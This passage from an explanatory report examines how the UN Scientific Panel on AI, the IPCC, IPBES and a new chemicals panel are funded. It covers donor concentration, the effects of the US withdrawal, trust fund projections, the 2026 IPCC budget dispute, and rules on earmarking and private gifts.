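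Any of these sums may differ from what the donor gave for the panel. Germany paid into the fund when the fund's main AI project was the advisory body. The secretariat may have been thanking Germany for an unspent part of that gift or for a newer contribution. Japan and Spain may have paid into the fund after March 2026, used another UN account or given only in-kind help.

Spain's contribution was probably at least partly in kind. Its delegation offered to host the meeting during the Assembly's debate on the appointments, and the panel met in Madrid that April, according to the United Nations' *News and Resources* page. Such help never enters the fund, but it works much like earmarked money because the host knows which meeting it is supporting. Bengio credited the Madrid meeting with settling the structure of the report. There is no sign that Spain used its role as host to influence what the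 experts wrote.

The UN could almost certainly publish more. Twelve donors have paid into the trust fund, but the secretariat thanked only two of them for supporting the panel. It must be able to tell the panel's supporters from the fund's other donors, and its records very likely show how much each supporter gave.

The published list of four donors doesn't show how much each gave, so it can't be used to judge their financial leverage. If they contributed equally, losing one would cut the panel's outside support by a quarter. If one gave 85% and the others 5% each, the effective number of donors would be under 1.4, and the panel would depend on a single payer almost as heavily as the Safety Report does.

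### A secretariat that raises its own money

The panel's report lists 21 people in the secretariat, compared with 14 for the Safety Report. Nine, including Gill, work at ODET. Three from UNU help with editing and drafting. The other nine are rapporteurs on loan from five UN bodies, including ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. Their employers presumably still pay them, so in practice "existing resources" means that other parts of the UN contribute staff time.

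Two of the ODET staff handle "Fundraising & Logistics". One of them is also a contact for the Digital Cooperation Fund, as is one of the officials who coordinate the secretariat. It makes sense for officials to ask for money so that scientists don't have to, although Bengio has had to anyway. The drawback is that the people who need to keep donors happy work alongside the people who organise the panel's meetings and drafts.

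The UN has tried to keep this from affecting the text. According to a note in the report, the three drafting staff answer to the panel on the substance and language of what they write, and to UNU on administrative matters. They still have to follow the secretariat's timetable and share their drafts with it. An ODET official who disliked a paragraph could comment on it but could not order a drafter to change it. Nor could ODET threaten the drafter's job directly, since UNU is the employer.

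This arrangement is better than having ODET employ the drafters, but it is incomplete. UNU votes on the committee that allocates the trust fund's money, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with ODET. The note does not reveal who pays the three salaries. It also covers only the drafting staff, not the nine rapporteurs, several of whom come from agencies with AI policies to promote. The rapporteurs may have little influence if they mainly take notes, but the report does not describe their duties.

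According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to entrust the secretariat to ODET. They preferred to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that work on the subject. Oweke writes that competition for donations leads these bodies to fight over mandates, lobby governments for decisions that strengthen them at others' expense, and interpret UN rules to suit themselves. For these reasons, he writes, governments wanted the UN to give the panel administrative and logistical help but stay out of its working procedures and the content of its reports.

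Oweke represented one side in the negotiations and gives no example of a particular office doing any of this. Still, the outcome fits his account of the incentives. Negotiators struck ODET, ITU and UNESCO from the draft in 2025, but all three are in the secretariat, which ODET coordinates. The trust fund that ODET chairs also paid for a project to keep scientists and officials engaged during the negotiations. The fund's annual report lists the adoption of resolution 79/325 among the results the project contributed to.

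This gives ODET a stake in the panel's success, because a well-known panel attracts donors to a fund that ODET also draws on. The most likely effect on the panel's work is pressure for frequent, visible output on subjects donors care about. ODET would find it much harder to change a finding, because 40 experts with their own reputations would have to go along with it.

### The dispute over disclosure

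A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers from Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent. They objected that the report named donors without giving amounts, conditions or a split between cash and in-kind support, and wrote that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". They also found it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and firms depends on three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth.

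They wrote that the gaps were "not evidence of capture", but complained that outsiders cannot check for it. They asked the UN to publish the amounts and conditions of contributions, to pool the money, and to separate the panel's scientific work from a secretariat housed in an office with its own policy mandate.

Tucker and colleagues are right about the donors page, but they overlook some of what the UN publishes. The Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office releases certified accounts every year and posts contributions online as they arrive, so anyone can look up what Germany and Omidyar have paid into the fund. The accounts don't show how much of this went to the panel, and they leave out in-kind support, so a reader of both documents would still not know what Spain's help was worth. The researchers also don't mention the rule on drafting staff, which partly provides the separation they ask for.

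The fund bars donors from earmarking money for single projects, which offers some reassurance about the conditions they can attach, but the ban covers only money that passes through the fund. A government that lends a venue or a member of staff makes its own arrangement with the UN, and the terms may never become public.

The UN's general explanation of the panel's independence deals more with instructions than with money. The panel's members have the legal status of "experts on mission" for the UN and are subject to its regulations on conduct. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. In its FAQ, the UN says that members must also disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and it describes the secretariat's role as "enabling". The panel states in its report that it had full discretion over the content.

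These are good safeguards against a donor that tells an expert what to write. They offer less protection against a secretariat that doesn't want to upset a donor, or a co-chair who has to ask governments to pay for the next meeting. Publishing the amounts would not remove that pressure, but it would let readers judge how strong it was likely to be. It would also cost the UN almost nothing, so the omission is hard to defend. The simplest explanation is haste, since the panel had only three months between its first meeting and its report.

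As of early December 2026, the UN still did not appear to have announced another donor to the panel or published an itemised account of the first four contributions, and haste is a weaker excuse after so many months.

### Paying for the next report

The experts will need to meet again before their next report in May 2027, and the United States is unlikely to help pay. In February 2026 it forced a recorded vote on the appointments to the panel, which it called an overreach of the UN's mandate. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while 117 countries voted in favour.

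Relying on gifts partly protects the panel from this opposition. The United States has never contributed, so it has no funding to withdraw, and the UN budget has no separate line for the panel that it could try to cut. It can still press for cuts to the offices that lend the panel staff, and it will have a vote if the Assembly considers the panel's future in 2027 or 2028.

Under the trust fund's current rules, all the activities it pays for must end by 31 December 2028, about two months before the experts' terms run out. The steering committee can extend the fund without asking the General Assembly, and probably will if donors are still interested. Until it does, donors cannot support the panel's first members for their whole term through the UN's chosen fund.

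## How is the IPCC paid for, and what happened when the United States stopped paying?

Governments pay for the IPCC through voluntary contributions to its trust fund. The United States has given about 30% of the money since 1989, more than four times as much as the next donor, and it has stopped paying twice. Other donors made up for the first stop, in 2017, but not for the second, in 2025, so the IPCC covered the gap from savings that could run out in 2028. But the American withdrawal explains less than half of that gap, because the IPCC was already spending more than it received while the United States was still paying.

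### The trust fund and the costs outside it

Member governments and the European Union have supplied 88% of the cash paid into the fund. Nearly all the rest has come from three UN bodies. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, whose negotiators rely on IPCC reports, has given CHF 12.5 million, more than the IPCC's two parent bodies, the WMO and UNEP, combined. Foundations and private individuals have given less than 0.1%.

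The parent bodies help mainly by paying the IPCC's two most senior officials. Their cash contributions are small and irregular. The WMO gave CHF 125,000 in 2025 and nothing in the two years before. In 2026 the fund began paying the WMO CHF 300,000 a year for administrative services, so the WMO may well receive more cash from the IPCC than it gives.

The largest costs outside the fund, apart from the authors' time, are probably those of the technical support units. In 2025 the IPCC thanked 12 governments for supporting these units, including those of China, France, Japan, Malaysia and the United States. Most of them pay their own institutes or staff directly, so the money doesn't pass through the IPCC's accounts. The exception is Japan, where the money for the unit it hosts does. That unit supports the IPCC's task force on national greenhouse gas inventories, which sets the methods countries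 use to count their emissions.

Japan paid CHF 990,930 for that unit in 2024. If the three working groups' units each cost about the same, governments spend roughly CHF 4 million a year on the four units, slightly more than all donors together gave the trust fund in 2025.

Counting this money also changes the ranking of donors. Japan ranks ninth among contributors to the trust fund, with CHF 6.1 million since 1989, but it has paid another CHF 41 million for its unit, for a total of CHF 47 million. The American total is CHF 56 million, including some early payments for translation and publishing. By this measure the IPCC has had two very large donors, and Japan has never stopped paying. However, Japan's money is mostly tied to a single unit in Japan, so the secretariat cannot use that part to fly a delegate from Malawi to a meeting, for example.

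### Who gives and who doesn't

These were the largest contributors to the trust fund by June 2025:

| Donor | CHF million since 1989 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.4 | 30.1% |
| European Union | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| UN climate convention | 12.5 | 7.1% |
| Germany | 12.1 | 6.8% |
| France | 11.3 | 6.4% |
| Norway | 9.7 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 7.9 | 4.4% |
| All others | 57.7 | 32.6% |

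In 2024 only 26 of the 195 member countries contributed, or 27 counting Cambodia, whose CHF 213 arrived on 31 December and went into the next year's accounts. Only 62 countries have contributed at any time since the fund began.

Many of the 133 are poor countries whose delegates the fund exists to support, and nobody expects them to give much. But India and Brazil have never contributed money either. Saudi Arabia has given CHF 16,500 in total, about the cost of four supported journeys, and nothing since 2009. China has given CHF 285,320 over more than three decades. These countries do provide authors and reviewers, and China also supports a technical unit. Still, a few dozen governments, most of them European, provide almost all of the pooled money.

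The IPCC depends on its largest donor much more in some years than in others. Comparing the concentration index for 2016 and 2017 shows this most clearly, because the United States paid its usual amount in 2016 and nothing in 2017. In 2024 the United States was paying again, though less than before.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total contributions, CHF million | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
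| US share | 45% | 0% | 27% |
| Member countries contributing | 21 | 29 | 26 |
| Concentration index (H) | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Effective number of donors | 4.5 | 14.7 | 8.7 |

The IPCC's income was as concentrated in 2016 as if four or five donors had given equal amounts, and in 2017 as if nearly 15 had. Losing the US contribution would have caused most of this change by itself, because the other donors' contributions were already spread fairly evenly in 2016. Total income still rose slightly, because eight more countries contributed and several existing donors gave far more.

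### The American record

For most of the IPCC's history, the United States was by far its most reliable large donor. It supplied 39% of all contributions up to 2009 and 38% from 2010 to 2016. In the second period it gave CHF 1.86 million to CHF 2.06 million a year, while payments from Germany, France and the European Union rose and fell by hundreds of thousands of francs.

The United States first stopped paying in 2017, the first year of Donald Trump's first term, when its contribution fell from CHF 1.96 million to zero. Other donors' recorded gifts rose by CHF 2.2 million. The United Kingdom's rose from CHF 139,000 to CHF 597,000, Norway's from CHF 58,000 to CHF 455,000, and Sweden's from CHF 80,000 to CHF 393,000.

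These figures slightly overstate what donors paid in 2017, because about CHF 800,000 of that year's total was pledged money that did not arrive until 2018 or 2019. In cash, other donors probably replaced somewhat more than half of the American money in the first year.

Over the four years of that term they gave much more. Excluding the United States, contributions rose from an average of CHF 2.8 million a year between 2013 and 2016 to CHF 6.6 million a year between 2017 and 2020. France's pledge of CHF 4.7 million in 2018 accounts for a good part of the rise, though half of that pledge arrived after the term ended. Denmark promised CHF 1.5 million and Norway gave CHF 1.4 million in the same year. Mexico and Russia, which rarely contribute, also gave large amounts by their standards. The IPCC ended up with more money than it had before the United States stopped paying.

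The stop also lasted only one of the Trump administration's four years, 2017. The United States contributed CHF 388,000 for 2018, CHF 382,000 for 2019 and CHF 729,000 for 2020, all well below the old level.

Under President Joe Biden, US contributions recovered to between CHF 1.3 million and CHF 1.45 million a year. The average in the IPCC's table is CHF 1.38 million (about $1.5 million at the exchange rates of the time), or 70% of what the country gave in 2016. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a higher average of $1.7 million.

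The second break began in early 2025. The United States gave the trust fund nothing that year and also ended support in kind. In February the government kept its delegates away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China, and NASA ended its contract for staff who supported Working Group III, which assesses ways to cut emissions. The group's American co-chair, Katherine Calvin, was NASA's chief scientist at the time.

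Working Group III also has a support unit in Malaysia, the home of its other co-chair, which lessened the disruption. The IPCC's 2025 budget included money earmarked for that unit, some of it from US gifts made in 2023 and 2024, so American money was still available in Malaysia after the US government had ended its own part of the work. That may be why the IPCC still listed the United States among the units' supporters in October 2025.

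A technical support unit is harder to replace than money, because its staff know the drafts, the authors and the review system. The missing US contributions had no immediate effect on the IPCC's meetings, because its trust fund held CHF 17.8 million at the start of 2025, enough to cover more than two years' spending.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. This changed little at first for the IPCC's trust fund, because the United States had already stopped paying. The main financial effect is to lower expectations of future payments. In 2017 the secretariat could hope for some American funding to return within a year, and it did. After a formal withdrawal, it would be unwise to plan for any American money before a change of president.

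The memorandum could also reduce the IPCC's income indirectly. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, which was already short of money, gives the IPCC about CHF 230,000 a year. If the secretariat has to make deeper cuts, this contribution is an obvious thing to cut.

### Why nobody filled the gap in 2025

In 2025 the United States contributed nothing, and other donors did not make up the loss. Together they gave CHF 3.8 million, by the secretariat's preliminary count, compared with CHF 3.84 million in 2024. Total contributions in 2025 were lower than in any year from 2010 to 2024.

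But the larger fall had come a year earlier, when contributions dropped from CHF 8.8 million in 2023 to CHF 5.3 million in 2024. The United States was still paying then and had slightly increased its contribution. Nearly all of the drop came from the European Union, which gave CHF 3.1 million in 2023 and CHF 40,000 in 2024. The EU tends to pay in large, irregular amounts, so 2023 was probably exceptional, and comparing later years with it makes the decline look worse than it was. Even so, the United States accounts for little more than a quarter of the CHF 5 million fall in annual contributions between 2023 and 2025.

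By the time the United States stopped paying for a second time, the donors that had stepped in after the first were giving less or nothing. The Netherlands gave about CHF 100,000 a year until 2022 and nothing in 2023 or 2024. Denmark, which has given more than CHF 5 million in total, made its last recorded pledge in 2018.

The IPCC secretariat wrote to member governments in July 2025 to request larger contributions. In October the chair, the British energy researcher Jim Skea, urged them to provide predictable funding over several years, according to the IPCC's official record of its Lima session (2026). The secretariat also saved what money it could without cutting scientific work. It reduced staff travel, scheduled meetings back to back, found outside money for its pavilions at climate summits and left a junior post vacant.

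The IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025, CHF 3.1 million more than it received. If the United States had given its usual CHF 1.4 million, the deficit would still have been CHF 1.7 million.

### The figures near 30%

Press reports often attach the number 30% to the American withdrawal, but they use it for different things. Inside Climate News writes that the value of the trust fund has fallen by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because of the loss of US money. The Lowy Institute describes the shortfall left by the United States as roughly 30% of the fund's value. And the United States has given 30% of all contributions since 1989. Several quantities happen to lie close together:

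| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| US share of all contributions, 1989 to June 2025 | 30% |
| US share of contributions in 2024 | 27% |
| Fall in yearly contributions from 2024 to 2025 | 28% |
| Fall in the fund's cash balance during 2025 | 17% |
| The US gift for 2024, compared with the balance at the start of 2026 | 10% |

The first three figures describe money coming in, and the last two describe the fund's balance. The Inside Climate News figure is plausible as a fall in the balance over about two years. The fund would have had to hold about CHF 21 million at its peak, and spending already exceeded contributions in 2024. But the United States did not cause all of that fall. The Lowy Institute seems to have conflated the loss of the American contribution with the fall in the balance, since one missing American contribution is about a tenth of the fund, not three-tenths.

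The 27% is the most useful figure for judging how much leverage the United States had, because it measures how much of a recent year's income depended on one government's decision. The 30% since 1989 includes decades when the American share was much higher.

### How long the money could last

In March 2026 the secretariat gave member governments a projection of the fund's year-end balances for the rest of the current report cycle, which ends in 2029. The projection starts from the CHF 14.7 million that the fund held on 1 January 2026.

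The middle column of balances below assumes that contributions stay at the 2025 level of CHF 3.8 million a year and that the IPCC carries out its full programme. The last column adds CHF 1.4 million a year, roughly what the United States gave under Biden. All amounts are in millions of Swiss francs.

| Year | Spending | Year-end balance, income of 3.8 | Year-end balance with US money, income of 5.2 |
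|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| 2027 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 2028 | 7.6 | −0.1 | 4.1 |
| 2029 | 6.7 | −3.0 | 2.6 |

Without American money or any other new income, the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, a year before the cycle closes. If the United States resumed paying, the IPCC could finish the cycle but would have very little left to start the next one, so the problem would only be postponed by a few years.

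The secretariat wants to keep CHF 5 million to cover staff contracts and other commitments in an orderly closure of the IPCC. If income stays flat, the balance would fall below that amount in the second half of 2027. This date matters more than the date the fund would reach zero, because a secretariat with less than CHF 5 million would have to start planning its own closure at the busiest point of the cycle.

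The spending figures are lower than the IPCC's official budgets. For 2026 the secretariat expects to spend CHF 8.8 million against a proposed budget of CHF 12.1 million, because some people whose travel is funded don't come and some meetings cost less than the standard rates. The projection already includes these usual savings, so governments can't expect them to reduce spending further.

### Three levels of income and three levels of spending

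The secretariat combined three assumptions about contributions with three about spending. Under the first, donors give as much as the IPCC spends, and the balance stays at CHF 14.7 million. Under the second, they give just enough for the IPCC to finish the cycle with CHF 5 million left. Under the third, they go on giving CHF 3.8 million a year. The results are again in millions of Swiss francs, with the change from 2025 in brackets:

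| | Full programme | Significant cuts | Severe cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending, 2026 to 2029 | 32.9 | 26.2 | 17.4 |
| Yearly income needed to match spending | 8.23 (+116%) | 6.55 (+72%) | 4.35 (+14%) |
| Yearly income needed to end with 5 in the bank | 5.8 (+52%) | 4.1 (+8%) | 1.9 (−50%) |
| Balance at the end of 2029 if income stays at 3.8 | −3.0 | 3.7 | 12.5 |

The full programme would cost more than twice what donors gave in 2025. Donors gave enough to cover it in 2018, when France and Denmark made their long pledges, and in 2023, when the EU made its largest payment, but they have never sustained that level. The second row is a more realistic target. The IPCC needs another CHF 2 million a year to finish the cycle without cutting anything or spending its closure money, which is almost exactly what the United States gave in 2016.

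Under the "significant" cuts, most meetings would move online from 2027. Governments would still hold their main sessions in person, and the elected leadership would meet in person once a year. Each working group's authors would meet in person only once more, for their fourth and last meeting. They currently have several in-person meetings, where they do much of their arguing about what the evidence shows.

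Editing and translation into five languages would cover only the summaries for policymakers and the glossaries. An official in Senegal could read the main findings in French but would have to read the full chapters in English. The IPCC would print far fewer copies, halve its spending on media training, cut travel to outreach events by 50 to 70%, and employ no interns. It would also halve funding for the software countries use to compile their emission inventories and for the accompanying database of emission factors. Many poorer countries would find it hard to replace these tools.

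The "severe" option would rule out in-person meetings and all editing, translation and printing. It would also stop all trust fund money for the inventory software and the database, end the allowance of up to CHF 50,000 a year that co-chairs can request, and suspend non-essential updates to the IPCC's website. With these cuts, the fund would start growing again from 2027, even if income stayed at its 2025 level.

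The IPCC met online during the COVID-19 pandemic and still completed its reports. Severe cuts would therefore probably not stop the science, but they would change who takes part. Ending in-person meetings saves the fund money mainly by cutting travel support for developing countries and economies in transition. Online sessions are open to everyone in principle, but a delegate joining at three in the morning on a poor connection has less say than one in Geneva.

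All three spending levels for 2026 are between CHF 8.3 million and CHF 8.8 million. The savings start in 2027, when significant cuts would reduce spending to CHF 7.1 million and severe cuts would reduce it to less than half that amount. Governments therefore had to choose by the end of 2026 to get the full savings.

### The secretariat's warning and the chair's calm

The secretariat concluded that it could not guarantee the completion of the cycle without new donors, larger gifts or lower spending. The head of UNEP, Inger Andersen, also raised the state of the fund when governments met in Bangkok that month, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which reports from inside UN environmental talks. The bulletin judged that the fund was likely to run out soon unless contributions rose or spending fell. Its analysis, quoted in IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures IPCC Unable to Find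 Common Ground on AR7 Timeline*, adds that quarrelsome sessions could add to costs if they run into extra days, each of which costs CHF 70,000 at the IPCC's standard rate.

Skea was more relaxed about the IPCC's funding. "I don't have existential angst about it at the moment," he told Inside Climate News after the Bangkok meeting. He said the IPCC should have enough money to finish its planned reports by 2029, though there were risks in the worst cases.

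Skea and the secretariat disagree less than it seems. Skea is right that the IPCC can finish the cycle if governments accept some cuts, since significant cuts would leave CHF 3.7 million at the end of 2029 even if income stayed flat. If the IPCC were willing to spend all its reserves, it could complete the full programme with CHF 4.55 million a year, only CHF 750,000 more than it received in 2025. France alone paid more than that each year from 2019 to 2022. But the secretariat is also right that nobody had promised the extra money and that an organisation shouldn't plan to end a cycle with no money left.

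The secretariat and Skea also each had a reason for their tone. The secretariat was writing a fundraising paper, and sounding alarmed can help raise money. Skea leads hundreds of unpaid authors, who might give up if they thought their reports would never appear. On the numbers alone, the secretariat has the stronger case about the IPCC's long-term future, and Skea has the stronger case about the current reports.

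Skea's calm also assumed that governments would go on approving budgets. That turned out to be the more immediate problem.

### The budget dispute of 2026

The IPCC's representative told delegates in Bonn in June 2026 that the panel had received only 19% of the year's budget and that this raised serious concerns about completing the cycle, PINA reported. The figure is weak evidence of a further decline, and may even be a sign of a modest recovery. If the approved budget was close to the CHF 12.1 million that the secretariat had proposed, 19% is about CHF 2.3 million, nearly twice the CHF 1.2 million received by the end of June 2025. Many large donors also pay in the second half of the year. Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had all paid nothing by mid-2025.

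Governments met again in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October to settle the budget and a long-running dispute over the timetable. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries wanted all three working group reports in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on climate change. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia led a group that wanted some of them in 2029. India argued that scientists from developing countries needed the slower schedule to take a meaningful part, according to Bomzan (2026) in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

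The IPCC can't work out what its meetings will cost until it knows when it will hold them, so it is hard to settle the budget without the timetable. Skea suspended the session with neither agreed. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the result as a "serious funding crisis". Lack of money was only part of the problem, because the fund still held millions that the secretariat could not have spent on work in 2027 without an approved budget for that year.

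In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget*, Daniela Schmidt of the University of Bristol, a former coordinating lead author, said that the failure to approve a budget put all the international work at risk. She suggested naming the countries that had blocked agreement. In early November, the new reports' authors warned about the funding shortage in an open letter, as Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*. Two weeks later, in *COP-Gespräche 2/3*, Elorza (2026) interviewed Claudia Hitaj, who represents Luxembourg at the IPCC, under a headline about the threat to the panel's existence. Luxembourg has given the trust fund less than CHF 40,000 since 1989.

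The session resumed online on 1 December, and early on 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027. It allows spending of about CHF 10 million, according to an AFP report in La Nación, *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. That is close to the CHF 9.8 million the secretariat had projected for the full programme, so governments appear to have chosen neither set of cuts. They put off deciding on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027.

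A French diplomatic source told AFP that the countries opposed to publication in 2028 had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. The source said they gave way when they faced a coalition from five continents and China changed its position. France was on the other side, so this account is partisan, but it fits what others report. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists China with Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and Kenya among the countries that had resisted the faster schedule.

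By June 2025 those five countries had given the trust fund CHF 629,000, or about 0.4% of everything it had received. The IPCC decides by consensus, so a government that has never paid can hold up the budget as easily as the largest donor can. When the United States withdrew its funding in 2025, the IPCC could draw on savings. In October 2026 a group of governments that had paid almost nothing nearly stopped the IPCC from using those savings.

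It is not yet clear how much the December agreement settled. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on the physical science of climate change, called that statement "optimistic" and even "misleading", and said the work would go on "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert McSweeney, a Carbon Brief editor, had also heard that the decision allows work only until the next session and postpones other important steps. If so, governments will have another chance to hold up the work in March.

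Delaying the reports would make the financial problem worse. If income stays flat and the IPCC carries out its full programme, its fund will run out around the end of 2028. One timetable still under discussion in October would schedule the last of the three working group reports for September 2028, just before the money runs out, and another for July 2029, when the IPCC would already need new funding. The comparison is rough because a faster schedule would also bring some costs forward, but governments that want more time for the reports will have to find a way to pay for it.

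The new budget gives the secretariat permission to spend but doesn't supply any of that money, and no government appears to have announced a pledge large enough to replace the American contribution. If donors give CHF 3.8 million a year in 2026 and 2027 and the IPCC spends as planned, the fund will hold about CHF 3.7 million at the end of 2027, well under the CHF 5 million it has set aside for closing down.

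## How are other assessment bodies paid for, and are compulsory dues safer?

Compulsory dues would spare a body like the IPCC its yearly search for donors, but members might still not pay. UN members are legally required to fund its core work, yet in January 2026 the UN warned that it could run out of cash, mainly because the United States had not paid its dues. Dues are better at protecting a body from a government that wants to punish it for one report. Strict rules on gifts can provide some of the same protection, and the UN-backed panel on biodiversity has had such rules for more than a decade.

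### The biodiversity panel's rules for donors

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate change. Governments founded it in 2012, and more than 150 have joined. Like the IPCC, it relies on voluntary contributions to a trust fund, which UNEP administers. Germany provides the secretariat's offices in Bonn.

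The *Financial procedures for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services* (IPBES) allow governments, UN bodies, companies and foundations to contribute, but private money may not exceed public money in any two-year budget period.

This ceiling is quite loose because it applies to private donors as a group. A single foundation could supply half of all the money and have more financial leverage than any government. The ceiling also falls when public funding does. If governments cut their contributions from $12 million to $8 million, private donors could give no more than $8 million. The rule stops IPBES from becoming mainly privately funded, but it also limits how far private donors can make up for cuts in public funding.

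IPBES has stricter rules on what donors can ask for. Contributions may not "orient the work" of the platform, and donors may not give anonymously or earmark ordinary gifts. A donor may pay extra for a specific activity only if the Plenary, the meeting of all member governments, has already approved that activity. The Plenary must also approve any such gift above $300,000. The Bureau, a committee of officers elected by the governments, approves smaller ones.

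Suppose a foundation wants to give $250,000 for an assessment of pollution. IPBES could not accept the money until governments had decided to carry out the assessment. After that, the Bureau could accept it without waiting for the next Plenary, because the gift is below the $300,000 threshold. The donor can therefore speed up work that governments want but cannot order work of its own. The weak point is that the threshold applies to each activity separately, so a donor could give large sums to several activities without the Plenary's approval.

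Private donors face further checks. IPBES's first private gift, an undisclosed sum, came from the luxury goods company Kering, according to Cuff's *International biodiversity experts net first ever private sector donation*. UNEP's lawyers can take up to a year to vet a company before IPBES works with it formally, an IPBES official told Inter Press Service. Provisional guidance in IPBES's *Financial and budgetary arrangements* (2021) also kept private donors' names and logos off its reports, so a company couldn't use the cover of an assessment as advertising. Governments can still see who gave, because the secretariat has to report contributions to them.

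The rules do less to provide financial security. IPBES must hold a reserve of 10% of its average annual budget, enough for about five weeks of spending. The reserve is meant to cover short delays in payment and could not replace a large donor's contributions. It would probably not cover an orderly closure either, although the procedures require a year's notice before the secretariat closes and make the trust fund pay the costs. The IPCC, by comparison, aims to keep CHF 5 million in reserve, about half its planned spending for 2027.

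Some of IPBES's other provisions would be useful elsewhere. It normally writes off a pledge that is 12 months overdue, so old promises don't make its finances look better than they are. Its secretariat must value in-kind contributions where it can, which the UN panel on AI has not done in public. If the fund holds less than the approved budget, the head of the secretariat can cut spending with the Bureau's consent, without waiting for all the governments to meet.

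### IPBES without the United States

The January 2026 memorandum withdrew the United States from both the IPCC and IPBES. A few weeks later, the IPBES chair, David Obura, told governments meeting in Manchester that it needed to raise $2.5 million a year to close its budget gap (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026, *Summary of the Twelfth Session of the Plenary*). Obura linked the gap to the American withdrawal, but the withdrawal probably did not cause all of it. The governments also noted "with concern" how few members contribute and how little progress IPBES had made in finding more contributors.

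At the meeting, France promised an additional €300,000, Japan $200,000 and the United Kingdom £500,000. Together that is about $1.2 million, half of what Obura asked for. But the UK's pledge may amount to a cut, because it gave £1.3 million in 2025. If it gives nothing more in 2026, its contribution will fall by about $1.1 million, roughly twice what France and Japan promised between them.

Bansard and colleagues write that the IPBES community showed it was determined not to let the withdrawal hold up its work. Their bulletin is usually reliable, but the IPBES secretariat paid for its coverage of this meeting. The governments' decisions were also more cautious than that judgement implies. The governments put off choosing a new assessment until late 2027, partly because of the financial situation, although many already favoured pollution as the subject. They also told the secretariat to look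 for ways to strengthen its fundraising unit within the existing budget.

This also happened in 2017, when governments had pledged so little that IPBES adopted a budget with no money to start any of its waiting assessments, IISD reported. One of these was probably the assessment of the sustainable use of wild species, whose outline governments approved at the same meeting. They approved the finished summary in July 2022. An IPBES assessment normally takes four years, so the shortage may have delayed this one by about a year. The shortage did not stop the work, and no one has shown that it changed the work.

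By the end of the Manchester meeting, no country had offered to host the next Plenary, and IPBES expects hosts to share the cost. IPBES's *Detailed cost of individual deliverables of the work programme* puts the cost of supporting one participant at $3,000 for a three-day meeting and $3,750 for a longer one, and generally assumes that three-quarters of participants need support. A longer meeting of 100 people would therefore cost about $280,000 in support. For venues and most technical support units, IPBES budgets on the assumption that a host will contribute about as much as it does. Without a host, the trust fund would have to pay more or the meeting would have to be smaller.

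IPBES has one advantage over the IPCC, which is that its members adopted budgets for both 2026 and 2027 in Manchester, along with a provisional one for 2028. Both bodies need consensus to adopt a budget, so one government can block it, but that government has fewer chances to do so when the IPBES Plenary settles two years at once. A dispute in late 2026 could not have left IPBES without permission to spend in 2027, as nearly happened to the IPCC.

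### A chemicals panel that couldn't agree on a trust fund

In June 2025 governments founded a third environmental body, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. Just negotiating its creation was expensive. Projected spending from 2022 to March 2025 came to $9.0 million, about what the IPCC spends in a year. Donors had given or pledged $7.6 million by the end of October 2024, according to UNEP's *Contributions and pledges, 2024 budget and expenditures and proposed 2025 budget* (2024):

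| Contributor | US dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2,687,599 | 35% |
| Norway | 1,429,582 | 19% |
| European Commission | 826,720 | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 594,069 | 8% |
| UNEP | 578,000 | 8% |
| France | 562,829 | 7% |
| Eight other governments | 919,557 | 12% |

The effective number of donors was 5.2, so the negotiations depended on a few payers about as much as the IPCC did in 2016. The largest payer here, though, was Switzerland, while the United States gave $128,713, less than 2%. With $1.4 million still missing, UNEP warned that the negotiators might not be able to finish.

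The delegates finished their negotiations and agreed that the panel would have a trust fund. Some delegations wanted the founding text to ban gifts that carried conditions, steered the panel's work or paid only for a chosen activity. Others replied that some governments can release money only for a named purpose. Many delegates cited IPBES's experience. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025), they compromised by banning earmarking "unless otherwise decided by the Plenary" and leaving the detailed financial procedures to the panel's first session.

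That session, in Geneva in February 2026, ended without a trust fund. The first draft of the decision asked UNEP to create the fund, invited contributions and required the secretariat to report on spending. Delegates asked whose financial rules would apply, since the panel had none of its own, and the interim secretariat explained how the fund would work under UNEP's rules. Some delegations rejected those rules and pointed to the founding text's ban on conditions. One argued that conditions could damage the panel's scientific independence. The chair then proposed a single paragraph that would only establish the fund. Russia, Saudi Arabia and India refused, saying the procedure was unclear and not transparent (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026*, 2026).

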